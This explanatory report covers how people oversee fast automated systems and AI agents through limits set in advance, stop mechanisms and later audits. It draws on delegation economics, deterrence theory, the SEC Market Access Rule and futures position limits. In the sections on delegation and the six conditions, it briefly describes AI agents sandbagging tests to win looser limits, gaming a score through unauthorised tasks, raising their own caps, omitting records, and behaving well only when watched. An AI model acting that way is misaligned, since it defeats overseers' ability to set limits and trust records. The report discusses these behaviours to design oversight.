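# Limits set in advance and review afterwards as human oversight of fast automated systems

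## How can people oversee a machine without approving each action?

Human oversight of automated systems is how people watch, check, correct and stop machines that act on their behalf. Stock exchanges, chemical plants and aircraft have long relied on equipment that acts faster than an operator can follow, so the people responsible for it have had to stay in charge without approving each action. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own with tools such as code, web browsers or payment accounts. An agent told once to book a trip may search a dozen sites, fill in the forms and pay.

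One long-standing answer is to set limits beforehand, have a machine enforce them, keep a way to stop the system, and read the records afterwards.

### Where the person stands

People can oversee a machine in three ways. The most cautious is an approval step, often called "human in the loop", where the system waits for someone to say yes. For example, a coding assistant may ask before it deletes a file. Under live supervision, or "human on the loop", a person watches the system run and can intervene, but the system does not wait for approval. For example, a technician may watch a robot on a screen with a stop button within reach.

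In the third position, the person works before and after the action and may be absent while it happens. Beforehand, people set an ex ante limit, a bound that a machine enforces while the system acts, such as a $500 cap on any purchase an agent makes. Afterwards, people carry out an ex post audit, a review of what the system did based on its records, as when a manager reads through last month's purchases. This position has no settled name, but *Principles into Practice*, a teaching resource on military ethics, uses "after-the-loop" for the reviewing half.

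The phrase "human in the loop" can describe very different amounts of human involvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, in US weapons policy, a weapon is "human in the loop" if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles qualify, although nobody approves anything after launch. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents, reserves the phrase for a person who approves every consequential action before it runs. *Principles into Practice* warns that such terms are ambiguous until the speaker specifies which loop is meant. "Out of the loop" is also ambiguous, because it means that nobody intervenes during operation but leaves open whether anybody set limits on the system beforehand.

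Real systems mix these forms of oversight. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes how the company Dayos sorts its support tickets. An agent handles the easiest 60 percent, such as password resets, without an engineer. The user confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the fault, but an engineer must sign off before anything changes. The agent does not handle the last 10 percent, which includes security changes. Dayos groups the tickets by severity and by how easily someone can undo a mistake. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* reports a similar pattern among programmers. Human approval appeared in 36 percent of the loops studied, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems.

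### What waiting costs

Waiting for a person costs little when the machine is slow. In securities trading, computers route orders in thousandths or even millionths of a second. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), worked through an example when it adopted its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Trading algorithms could by then place more than 1,000 orders a second. Suppose one of them malfunctions and keeps sending orders for 300 shares at $20, so that each order is worth $6,000. If two minutes pass before anyone detects the problem, the sum runs:

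1,000 orders per second × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders

120,000 orders × $6,000 = $720 million

The $720 million is the notional value of the orders (price times quantity), not the loss. If all the orders were purchases and the firm later sold the shares at $19.90, it would lose half a percent, or $3.6 million. But it would first have to pay for, or get rid of, a huge holding it never wanted.

An approval step would have prevented this but made the business impossible. A clerk who spent five seconds on each order would need about 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, to review two minutes of trading. Live supervision avoids this delay, but in the SEC's example it comes too late. The faulty algorithm sends $6 million of orders every second, so a supervisor who stopped it within ten seconds would still have let through $60 million.

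A machine can act within that interval. A cap of $10 million on the total value of orders would block the algorithm in under two seconds. A cap on the size of a single order might block nothing, because an order for $6,000 is not unusual. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that automatic limits can act quickly and that they depend mainly on someone having chosen the right quantity to limit.

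AI agents usually take fewer actions per second than trading algorithms, but each action takes a person longer to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that a stream of permission requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) adds that confirming every action can remove the value of delegating the work. Regulators largely agree. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and Breeden (2026), in the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, called a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". These are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply to agents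 that act often. A person could still approve every action of an agent that makes two purchases a week.

### The four parts of the scheme

Overseeing a machine without approving each action has four parts, and a payroll system in IMDA's guidance illustrates most of them. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an AI agent to calculate and pay its salaries each month.

First, people set the limits. Before each payroll run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply, which expenses staff may claim, and the most the agent may transfer in total, which equals the base salaries plus a margin.

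Second, a machine enforces the limit. Every action of the payroll agent passes through separate secure hardware, which compares it with the director's terms and blocks anything outside them. The separation matters because the agent's underlying language model may misread a written instruction not to overspend, or hostile text in a document may override it. IMDA therefore advises organisations to prefer fixed system-level rules, such as making a tool unavailable to an agent instead of telling the agent not to use it.

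Third, a person or an automatic mechanism can stop the system altogether. The US weapons directive requires systems to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator. For AI agents, IMDA recommends procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline, and refusing actions by default when the human supervisors are unreachable. An automatic stop avoids the delay in the SEC's example, but a manual stop still depends on somebody noticing the problem.

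Fourth, people review the records and revise the limit. Terminal 3's system writes each step to a tamper-proof log, including the actions it blocked. A series of blocked transfers might mean that the agent is faulty or that the director set the ceiling too low. Reviewers also need to look at whole sequences of actions because, as Zhu and Cai observe, actions that are each permitted can add up to an outcome that nobody would have permitted. If that happens, the limits were wrong even though the system enforced them all, and someone has to revise them before the next run.

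The Terminal 3 case describes a design, not a track record. Traders and plant engineers have used the same parts for much longer, and have their own names for them:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | A limit that blocks the action and that the person or system acting cannot override | A bank's computer refuses any transfer above $10,000, whatever the clerk types |
| Soft limit | A limit that gives a warning which the person or system acting can dismiss | A screen queries an unusually large order and the trader clicks "continue" |
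| Operating envelope | The range of conditions or actions within which a system may run without asking anyone | An autopilot may fly only within certain altitudes, speeds and weather |
| Interlock | A device or program that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a set condition occurs | A factory robot stops when someone opens the door of its cage |
| Kill switch | A control that halts one firm's or one system's activity at once | A broker cancels all its open orders and sends no more |
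| Circuit breaker | A rule that pauses activity for everyone when some measure crosses a threshold | An exchange suspends trading after a steep fall in prices |
| Pre-trade control | An automatic check on an order before it reaches the exchange | A broker's system rejects an order priced far from the market |
| Position limit | A cap on how much of an asset or contract one party may hold | No trader may hold more than 5,000 wheat contracts |
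| Post-trade surveillance | The search of order and trade records for errors, manipulation and rule-breaking | An analyst looks for traders who keep placing and cancelling large orders |
| Open-ended task | A task whose steps, and whose possible harms, nobody can list in advance | A manager tells an agent to "increase our sales in Brazil" |

### The decisions that remain

People who work this way still make many decisions, though at different times. Before the system runs, they decide whether to use it, for what purpose, within what bounds, and who may change those bounds. The US policy on autonomous weapons places much of the human role at this stage. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not mean manual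 control of it.

While the system runs, people decide only whether to stop or restart it and what to do about any case it refers to them. Afterwards, they judge whether it acted well, repair what they can, settle who is responsible and decide whether to change the limits. How often they do this varies widely. Terminal 3's director sets a new ceiling every month and the reviewer at Dayos looks at tickets every two weeks, while the SEC's rule requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year. A badly chosen limit can stay in force longer when reviews are less frequent.

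Organisations may also divide these decisions among different people. IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build and monitor the agent, and users report problems. Because spreading the work can diffuse accountability, IMDA asks organisations to write down who is responsible for what.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that regulators and companies conflate two activities when they refer to human oversight. They define control as what operates before or during the system's activity to prevent failures. Oversight, in their terms, happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them, or give people an incentive to prevent future ones. A spending cap and a supervisor's use of a kill switch are therefore forms of control,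 while an audit of last month's spending is oversight. A board's decision about how much risk to accept is also oversight, even though the board makes it in advance.

Common usage of "oversight" is broader. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, which includes much of what Manheim and Homewood mean by control. The distinction between control and oversight can also depend on what one counts as the system. In Manheim and Homewood's example of an automated production line with human inspectors at the end, inspection is part of the system's control if one treats the line and the inspectors as a single system, but oversight of the line if one treats them as two.

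The distinction between oversight and control is still useful because the broader use of "oversight" hides the fact that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. An auditor who finds a dangerous pattern in the logs has prevented nothing until somebody changes a limit or switches something off. Limits also need review, because a machine can enforce a cap perfectly for years without anyone learning that it caps the wrong thing, unless someone examines the results.

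Manheim and Homewood argue that a limit can suffice with no person present only if its designers can specify the relevant system and all the situations in which the limit has to apply. Engineers do this routinely for a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Later review works only if reviewers can recognise a failure in the records, and it helps put things right only if someone can still reverse the harm. For example, a bank that catches a fraudulent payment in time can return the money. For AI systems whose risks nobody has yet identified, Manheim and Homewood doubt that either control or oversight is enough. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't show how far real limits and audits fall short of these requirements. Under what conditions do limits set in advance, a means of stopping the system and later review together keep people in control?

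## Why might limits and later review be enough in theory?

Economists have studied limits set in advance since the 1970s, usually for managers or regulated companies, under the name "delegation". An overseer has to leave a decision to an agent who knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. In the standard version, the overseer cannot pay the agent to behave better and can only choose which actions to permit. A wide range of permitted actions lets the agent use what it knows, but also lets it favor its own preferences in every decision.

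Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977. He proved that in a simple case the best rule is to permit one unbroken range of actions, according to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023). If the agent always wants more than the overseer does, only the upper end of the range matters, so the rule amounts to a cap. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that economists have used this result to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings imposed by regulators and maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

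### A spending cap, worked through

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent decide how much to spend on each repair job. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100,000. The agent knows θ but prefers to spend θ + b. The overseer knows b but not θ. If the agent spends a, the overseer's loss is (a − θ)², so underspending is as bad as overspending by the same amount, and doubling an error quadruples the loss. Let b be 0.2, so the agent wants to overspend by $20,000 on every job.

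With no limit, the agent overspends by b each time and the loss is b², or 0.040. The overseer could instead take the decision away from the agent and spend the same sum on every job. The best such sum is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083.

A cap, c, is a compromise between the two. The agent spends θ + b on smaller jobs and reaches the cap once θ passes c − b. Averaging over all jobs gives the expected loss:

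L(c) = (c − b)b² + ∫(c − θ)² dθ, where the integral runs from c − b to 1

L(c) = cb² + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3

The slope of this curve is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. That is the best cap, and with it the expected loss is:

L = b² − 4b³/3

For b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, or $80,000, and the loss is 0.029. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) derive the same cap for AI agents and suggest that it could represent a limit on spending, tool use or authorisation. The formula holds for b up to 0.5. If the agent's bias is larger, the best cap holds every job to 0.5, so using the agent is no better than setting a fixed sum.

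| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.2 | Loss if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Best cap | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| One fixed action | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The improvement comes from the more expensive jobs. On a job that needs $30,000, the agent spends $50,000 with or without the cap. On a $70,000 job, the cap reduces its spending from $90,000 to $80,000. On a $95,000 job, the cap leaves it $15,000 short, but without the cap it would overspend by $20,000. The cap binds only on jobs that need more than $60,000, and it equals the average need of those jobs, $80,000. Ball and Gao give this equality as the general condition for the best cap on a well-informed agent.

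The cap removes only about a quarter of the loss when b is 0.2. Of the 0.029 that remains, 0.024 comes from jobs under $60,000, where the agent overspends by $20,000 every time without reaching the limit. Someone would have to read the records to find that overspending.

An approval step could in principle remove all loss except that from delay, if a person worked out the right amount for every job before the agent spent anything. Approving every action is therefore better than the cap only if the loss from delay is less than 0.029 per action, which is the loss from an error of about $17,000 on every job. This comparison is generous to approval, because it assumes that the person can discover θ. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a monitor who knows the agent's bias but not the right action, and who can only let the agent act freely or impose a fixed default. With b = 0.2, an unbiased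 monitor would let the agent act, and the loss would be 0.040, which is higher than under the cap.

### When the overseer knows less

The example assumes that the agent's bias is constant and that the overseer knows both its size and how often each kind of job comes up.

Later work relaxed the first assumption. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that an unbroken range is still best if the agent's bias does not change much with circumstances, but that the overseer does better to permit only two actions if it changes a lot. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best set of permitted actions more generally and found that an unbroken range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the overseer's. A simple cap therefore suits an agent whose preferences differ slightly and predictably from the overseer's, but may be the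 wrong kind of limit for one whose preferences differ greatly.

For AI systems the assumption of a known bias is harder to defend, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls it unrealistic. Bergemann and colleagues work out what to do instead. Provided that none of the possible biases is very large, the best single cap is:

c = 1 − √(average bias² + variance of bias)

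Suppose the agent is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4. The average bias is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from 0.80 to about 0.72. The cap also reduces the expected loss by more than before, from 0.080 to 0.044. Uncertainty about an agent's bias is therefore a reason for tighter limits, even if the average bias is expected to be no worse.

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the overseer can learn about the agent's bias by testing it first if more capable agents are less biased. A weak agent cannot fake a high score, so it cannot get the looser cap that comes with one. If more capable agents are more biased, the overseer would want to give high scorers a tighter cap. But a capable agent could then do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, and get the looser cap meant for weak agents. In that case, testing is no better for the overseer than setting a single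 cap for everyone.

The benefit of an ordinary cap comes almost entirely from knowing which cases are common. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an overseer who cannot say how likely each case is, and judge limits by their worst case instead of their average. They prove that no fixed limit then beats the better of two crude options, full freedom and one fixed action. In the repair example, the $80,000 cap leaves an error of $20,000 on small jobs and creates an error of $20,000 in the other direction on a $100,000 job, so the worst case is exactly as bad as with no cap. Drawing the limits at random reduces the worst-case loss, but with b = 0.2 it falls only from 0.0400 to 0.0393.

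Setting limits is harder still when the agent makes several decisions at once. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds that a separate cap on each decision can be so strict that both the overseer and the agent would sometimes prefer a higher action. A joint limit allows the agent more discretion, though the best one is more complicated than a cap on the sum of the decisions.

### How review deters people

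A cap does nothing about an agent who misbehaves within it. When the agent is a person, the usual answer is to check afterwards and punish. The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker. In an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is worth f in money, the offender's expected utility is:

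p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the expected value of an offence is Y − pf, where Y is the gain, p is the chance of being caught and f is the penalty. The offence stops being worthwhile once pf exceeds Y. If a trader can make $1 million by breaking a rule and has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, including any profit the trader must hand back.

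The formula makes detection and punishment look interchangeable. Catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if people are indifferent to risk, the best policy in Becker's model is to catch very few offenders and punish them enormously. Becker did not think this would work in general. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. He also cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that offending usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. On that evidence, a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million would deter more people than a 5 percent chance of losing $20 million.

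The law of accidents has a similar formula, based on harm instead of gain. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if an injurer pays only with probability q, damages should be the harm divided by q. A firm that causes $1 million of harm and has a 5 percent chance of being held liable should pay $20 million if it is. This gives the firm a reason to weigh the full harm against the cost of preventing it, whereas Becker's threshold is meant to make the offence unprofitable.

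Both formulas fail when the offender is judgment-proof, the legal term for a party that cannot pay. A firm with $5 million in assets and a 5 percent chance of being caught can expect to lose at most $250,000, however large the fine, so any violation worth more than that is still profitable.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, uses this problem to ask when safety rules work better than liability after the harm. In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). It minimises:

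x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

In the model, a firm takes care according to the damages it expects to pay, which are limited by its assets and by the chance that someone sues. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, the firm has $5 million in assets and the chance of a suit is one half. The firm then takes only as much care as if the accident would do $2.5 million of harm. A safety rule avoids this because the firm must comply whatever its assets. But the regulator cannot tell which firms are riskier, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones.

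Rules work better than liability if firms can rarely pay for the harm they cause, if victims rarely sue, or if firms are much alike. Otherwise liability works better, because each firm knows its own risks. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) also compares administrative costs. Courts are expensive, but they cost money only after harm has happened, whereas regulators have to check every firm.

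Often the best choice is to use both a safety rule and liability. The rule sets a minimum, and the threat of liability persuades riskier firms to do more. The rule can then be somewhat looser than it would be alone. But adding liability achieves nothing if firms have so few assets that it hardly affects them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, object that inability to pay cannot fully explain safety rules, because governments often regulate large firms that could pay.

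Shavell's comparison is the closest thing in economics to an argument for combining limits set in advance with later audits. The match is imperfect because a legal standard does not block an action the way a machine does. Also, someone normally has to be hurt before there is a lawsuit, whereas an auditor can find a fault before it does any damage.

### What changes when the agent is software

An AI agent has no money to lose, so any penalty falls on its owner. Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof parties include holding liable whoever has some control over the party that cannot pay. Another is to require a minimum level of assets before anyone may take up a dangerous activity. A fine may therefore lead an owner to set better limits, if the owner can pay it and can control the agent.

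The second requirement is not trivial, because a loss to the owner does not by itself change what an AI agent does. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a firm whose agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The owner knows the agent's goals but cannot directly enforce how it uses the capacity, and cannot reverse the choice once the agent has carried it out. The agent gives some weight to the firm's profits, but losses across the whole economy would cut those profits without affecting the score. As such losses become more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agent, even though the owner is worse off.

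In Pinter's stylised model, owners can pay for verification that reduces the agent's incentive to divert capacity. If every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit is lost. People can still end up better off if all firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. These results depend on the model's assumptions about wages and what the agent values.

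A penalty could, in theory, deter the software itself. Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI system's preferences as shorthand for consistent behaviour, and point out that its designers can change its rewards without spending money. In the repair example, an artificial penalty of 2b for each unit spent would lead the agent to choose exactly θ, reducing the loss to zero. This requires the designers to know b and the agent to respond as the model assumes. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which repeated tests either expose a misaligned AI or induce it to behave well to avoid detection. That good behaviour is little evidence of how the AI will act when it can tell that nobody will check.

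For these reasons, audit of software works mainly by correction. The owner reads the records, finds a fault and changes the limit or the agent. The delegation model illustrates the benefit with the same agent, whose bias might be zero or 0.4. Suppose reviewers can tell in hindsight how much it should have spent on past jobs. They can then work out the bias, and remove the cap if it is zero or lower the cap to 0.6 if it is 0.4. This reduces the expected loss on later jobs from 0.044 to 0.037. Correction also has an advantage over punishment, because one change can apply to every copy of the agent at once.

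When review works by correction rather than deterrence, a larger penalty cannot make up for poor detection. Suppose a fault costs $7,000 a week and each weekly review has a 5 percent chance of finding it. On average, the fault will last 20 weeks and cost $140,000. Becker's regulator could respond to such a low detection rate with a larger fine, but an owner who relies on correction has to review more often or more effectively.

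### Six conditions

The assumptions behind these arguments translate into six conditions for a real scheme.

1. People can measure the harm. The overseer in the example could write down the loss and cap the very quantity that caused it. If the harm lies in something that nobody measures, the machine will enforce a cap on something else. A spending cap would not stop the repair agent from hiring cheap contractors who do dangerous work, and a review of the accounts would probably miss it too. Economists call a contract "incomplete" when it leaves out cases like this.

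2. The limit acts faster than harm builds up. The cap in the model blocks excess spending instantly. A real limit lets through the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to act. The faulty algorithm in the SEC's example sent $6 million of orders a second, so a limit that a computer checked once a minute could let through $360 million. At that speed it would function more like an audit.

3. The overseen system cannot change the limit. An agent has most to gain from lifting a cap when the cap constrains it most. On a $100,000 job, the repair agent wants to spend $120,000 and may spend only $80,000. If it can raise the cap whenever it likes, the expected loss returns to 0.040, as though there were no cap. The agent may also influence the limit indirectly, as when it underperforms on the test that determines how much freedom it gets.

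4. The records are complete. If half of all violations leave no trace, a 10 percent chance of detection becomes 5 percent, and the penalty needed to deter a person doubles. With software, a fault that leaves no record continues until someone notices the damage in another way. The problem is worse if the agent decides what to record, because the missing entries may be the ones that reviewers most need.

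5. The worst outcome inside the limit is survivable. Review comes after the event, so anything the limit permits can happen at least once. The best cap in the example minimises the average loss and does nothing for the worst case. Small permitted actions also add up. An agent with a $500 cap on each purchase, making 200 purchases a day, could spend $1.4 million between fortnightly reviews without breaking a rule. A second cap on the total would prevent that. If a permitted action could kill someone or bankrupt the firm, later correction comes too late and the firm may have nothing left to pay damages with, so the limit has to exclude the action or send it to a person for approval.

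6. Reviewers can tighten the limit. Learning that the repair agent's bias is 0.4 is worth nothing unless someone lowers the cap from 0.72 to 0.6. Reviewers without that power, or without access to someone who has it, can only describe the same fault in one report after another. Delay matters here too. If a fault costs $7,000 a week and a committee takes a month to approve the new cap, the firm loses about another $30,000 after the reviewers have done their job.

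## What do automatic limits check before a trade is sent?

US stockbrokers have had to run automatic checks on every order since July 2011, the deadline for complying with the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). The rule makes several of the conditions above legal duties. For example, the checks must happen before an order is sent, and the customer must not control them.

### Naked access

Only members can send orders to a US stock exchange. Everyone else trades through a member broker, whose identifying code appears on each order. By 2010 some brokers were letting fast-trading customers use that code to send orders to the exchange without going through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC cited one estimate that naked access made up 38 percent of daily volume in US shares, although a broker that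 wrote to the SEC put it at 10 to 38 percent.

Bypassing the broker saved time and helped customers keep their strategies secret. But the broker was still legally responsible for every order sent under its code, including orders it did not know about. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

The SEC pointed to past accidents. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm sent Google's shares down by as much as 93 percent, and many trades had to be cancelled. In 2009, the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. Such errors can happen under any arrangement, so the SEC applied the rule to all orders, including those a broker places for itself. The rule made naked access illegal by requiring every order to pass a check first.

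### One order through the checks

The rule contains no numbers. It requires controls that are "reasonably designed" for the broker's business, and each broker chooses its own thresholds.

The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its system must reject any order that would take the total over the threshold. The system must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is wrong or they seem to repeat earlier orders.

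Other checks concern the law. The system must block orders in securities that the customer or broker may not trade, and orders that break pre-trade rules, such as a trading halt. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the trading systems.

Suppose a hedge fund trades through a broker that has set the limits below. The fund already has $9.5 million of purchases and open orders. It then sends three orders, the first two for a share quoted at $40 and the third for a different share quoted at $50.

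| Check | Broker's setting | Order A: 5,000 shares at $40 | Order B: 40 shares at $5,000 | Order C: 8,000 shares at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Approved users only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Security | Not halted or restricted | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Size | At most 10,000 shares | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Value | At most $500,000 | $200,000, pass | $200,000, pass | $400,000, pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the quote | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
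| Repeats | At most 10 identical orders a second | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Total exposure | At most $10 million | $9.7 million, pass | $9.9 million, pass | $10.1 million, **fail** |

Before an order is sent, automatic limits check its price, its total value and whether it fits within a credit limit. The SEC gives the example of an order with the price and quantity typed into the wrong boxes. Swapping the two numbers leaves the order's value unchanged, so if the correct order would pass the value cap and the credit limit, the mistaken one will too, and only the price check will catch it.

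Order C passes every check that looks at one order alone, but the broker's system rejects it because, with order A, it would bring the fund's total to $10.1 million. The system rejects it even if none of the fund's open orders has yet led to a trade. Some firms had asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades and block further orders once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because a fast system can build up a large exposure before the first trades are counted.

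Counting every open order in full can overstate the risk, since some trading strategies place many orders and complete few of them. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders based on a reasonable model, provided they keep checking its accuracy. Suppose the fund has bought $4 million of shares and has $5.7 million of open orders after order A. If the broker counts open orders at half their value, order C brings the counted total to only $7.05 million and goes through. At that discount, the fund could have up to $12 million of open orders. If all were completed, say in a sudden fall in the market, it would hold $16 million of shares under a $10 million limit.

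A limit is also harder to apply when the customer trades on several exchanges, because a check at one may have no information about orders at the others. The SEC lets a broker divide a customer's limit between exchanges, so a $1 million limit across five exchanges might become $200,000 at each. But the broker can't raise the limit at one exchange to make up for unused credit at another, so a customer who wants to trade on only one exchange that day gets a fifth of its credit.

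The check for repeated orders is also difficult to set, because some customers send many identical orders on purpose. The setting in the table would block the malfunctioning algorithm in the SEC's earlier example at its eleventh order, after about a hundredth of a second. But firms told the SEC that a strict setting would also reject genuine orders, and the SEC replied that brokers should consider each customer's usual trading pattern.

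### Who may change the limits

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy the software from a vendor or use an exchange's tools, but the supplier must be independent of the customer. Only the broker may decide to change a setting. The SEC reasoned that a customer who ran the checks would be policing itself. Customers may still add stricter limits of their own.

Some firms objected that a sophisticated customer's software could be as good as the broker's. One firm added that using the broker's software might slow customers down and give the broker's own traders an advantage. The SEC accepted that some customers had effective technology, but kept the requirement because the broker is responsible for the trades.

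The one exception is that a broker can hand over particular legal checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. For example, the customer may know which securities its own client is barred from trading. The first broker remains responsible for the result, and it cannot hand over the credit limits or the checks for mistaken orders.

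The broker's exclusive control over the limit prevents the customer from raising it, but the broker can still raise it during the day. Brokers earn money when customers trade, so they have some reason to agree when a good customer asks for a higher limit.

The rule guards against badly chosen limits by requiring the broker to carry out and document a yearly review. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several firms wanted a compliance or risk officer to sign instead, and one pointed out that a chief executive is unlikely to be a specialist in computerised controls. The SEC expected specialists to do most of the work and the chief executive to spend about five hours on it. Signing makes the chief executive responsible, but five hours is not enough time to test the controls personally.

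### Before and after the trade

The broker's surveillance staff must immediately receive a report of each completed trade. They can use it to see how much the customer has actually bought or sold, and to stop trading that looks suspicious. The SEC asks them to search for fraud and manipulation "in a timely fashion", depending on the circumstances, but not necessarily at once.

Automatic limits check for errors and reviewers look for manipulation afterwards because a computer can recognise many errors from one order or a running total, while manipulation usually appears only in a pattern of trades. In a wash sale, for example, a trader secretly trades with themselves to make a share look actively traded. Each order may have an ordinary size and a sensible price, so a reviewer has to connect the two sides and find out who was behind them.

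In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which traders call RTS 6, requires a similar sequence from investment firms that trade by algorithm, with checks before an order, real-time alerts during trading, and further controls afterwards. The alerts add live supervision and are meant to show signs of disorderly trading or a breach of the limits set beforehand.

RTS 6 is more specific than the American rule about which checks a firm must run. Its section on *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range. It also requires caps on the value of an order, the number of units in it, and the number of messages a firm sends. The caps catch different problems. An order for 400,000 shares at $1 has a modest value but might be enormous for a rarely traded company. A message limit would stop a program that places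 and cancels the same order thousands of times, but a credit limit might not, because the program may never buy anything.

European exchanges must also run checks. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, as it appears in the handbook of the FCA, the British regulator, requires exchanges to apply price collars and caps on order value and volume. An exchange may therefore stop an error that gets past a firm's badly set limit. Some American firms had argued that exchanges should be responsible for such checks, because every order on an exchange would then face the same ones. The SEC welcomed exchange checks as an addition but left the main duty with brokers.

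### Limits on holdings

In futures markets, position limits are designed to stop a trader from gradually acquiring enough of a commodity to control its price, which none of these checks is designed to do. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. Most traders close their contracts before then, but those who still hold one in the "spot month", when it falls due, may have to deliver or accept the wheat.

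Suppose the approved warehouses hold enough wheat to settle 4,800 contracts, and one trader has bought 4,000. That trader can demand delivery of five-sixths of the available wheat. Sellers who don't have any must quickly find it elsewhere or pay the trader to release them from their contracts, and the trader can charge a great deal. The trader could have built up the holding with 400 orders for 10 contracts each, all at the market price and within the credit limit. A check on each order would not have stopped any of them, because none was a mistake.

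The US futures regulator, the CFTC, deals with this by limiting each trader's share of what sellers can deliver. Under the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), the spot-month limits for 25 commodities are at or below 25 percent of deliverable supply. Exchanges estimate the supply and the CFTC verifies the figures. In the example, the limit could be no higher than:

25% × 4,800 contracts = 1,200 contracts

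The CFTC set the same limit, 1,200, for corn, wheat and soybeans. Neeley (2020) reported in *CFTC Finalizes New Limits* that this doubled the earlier limit of 600.

The CFTC explains that limits are strictest in the spot month because traders may have to make physical delivery then. For some commodities, the limits tighten further as the last day approaches. The limit for live cattle, for example, falls from 600 contracts to 300 and then to 200.

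Outside the spot month, the CFTC sets limits for only nine agricultural commodities, using the number of contracts outstanding in the whole market. A trader may generally hold up to 10 percent of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5 percent of the rest. In a market with 250,000 contracts outstanding, the limit would be:

(10% × 50,000) + (2.5% × 200,000) = 10,000 contracts

For the other 16 commodities, exchanges can choose between position limits and accountability levels outside the spot month. A trader needs an exemption to exceed a position limit. If a trader exceeds an accountability level, the exchange can ask about the position, tell the trader to stop adding to it, or require a reduction. This lets a person consider the circumstances, but the decision then depends on that person's judgement.

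Position limits need exemptions because some large holdings reduce risk. For example, a grain merchant with full warehouses may sell many futures contracts to protect itself against falling grain prices. The CFTC exempts genuine hedges like this, so its limits apply to speculation.

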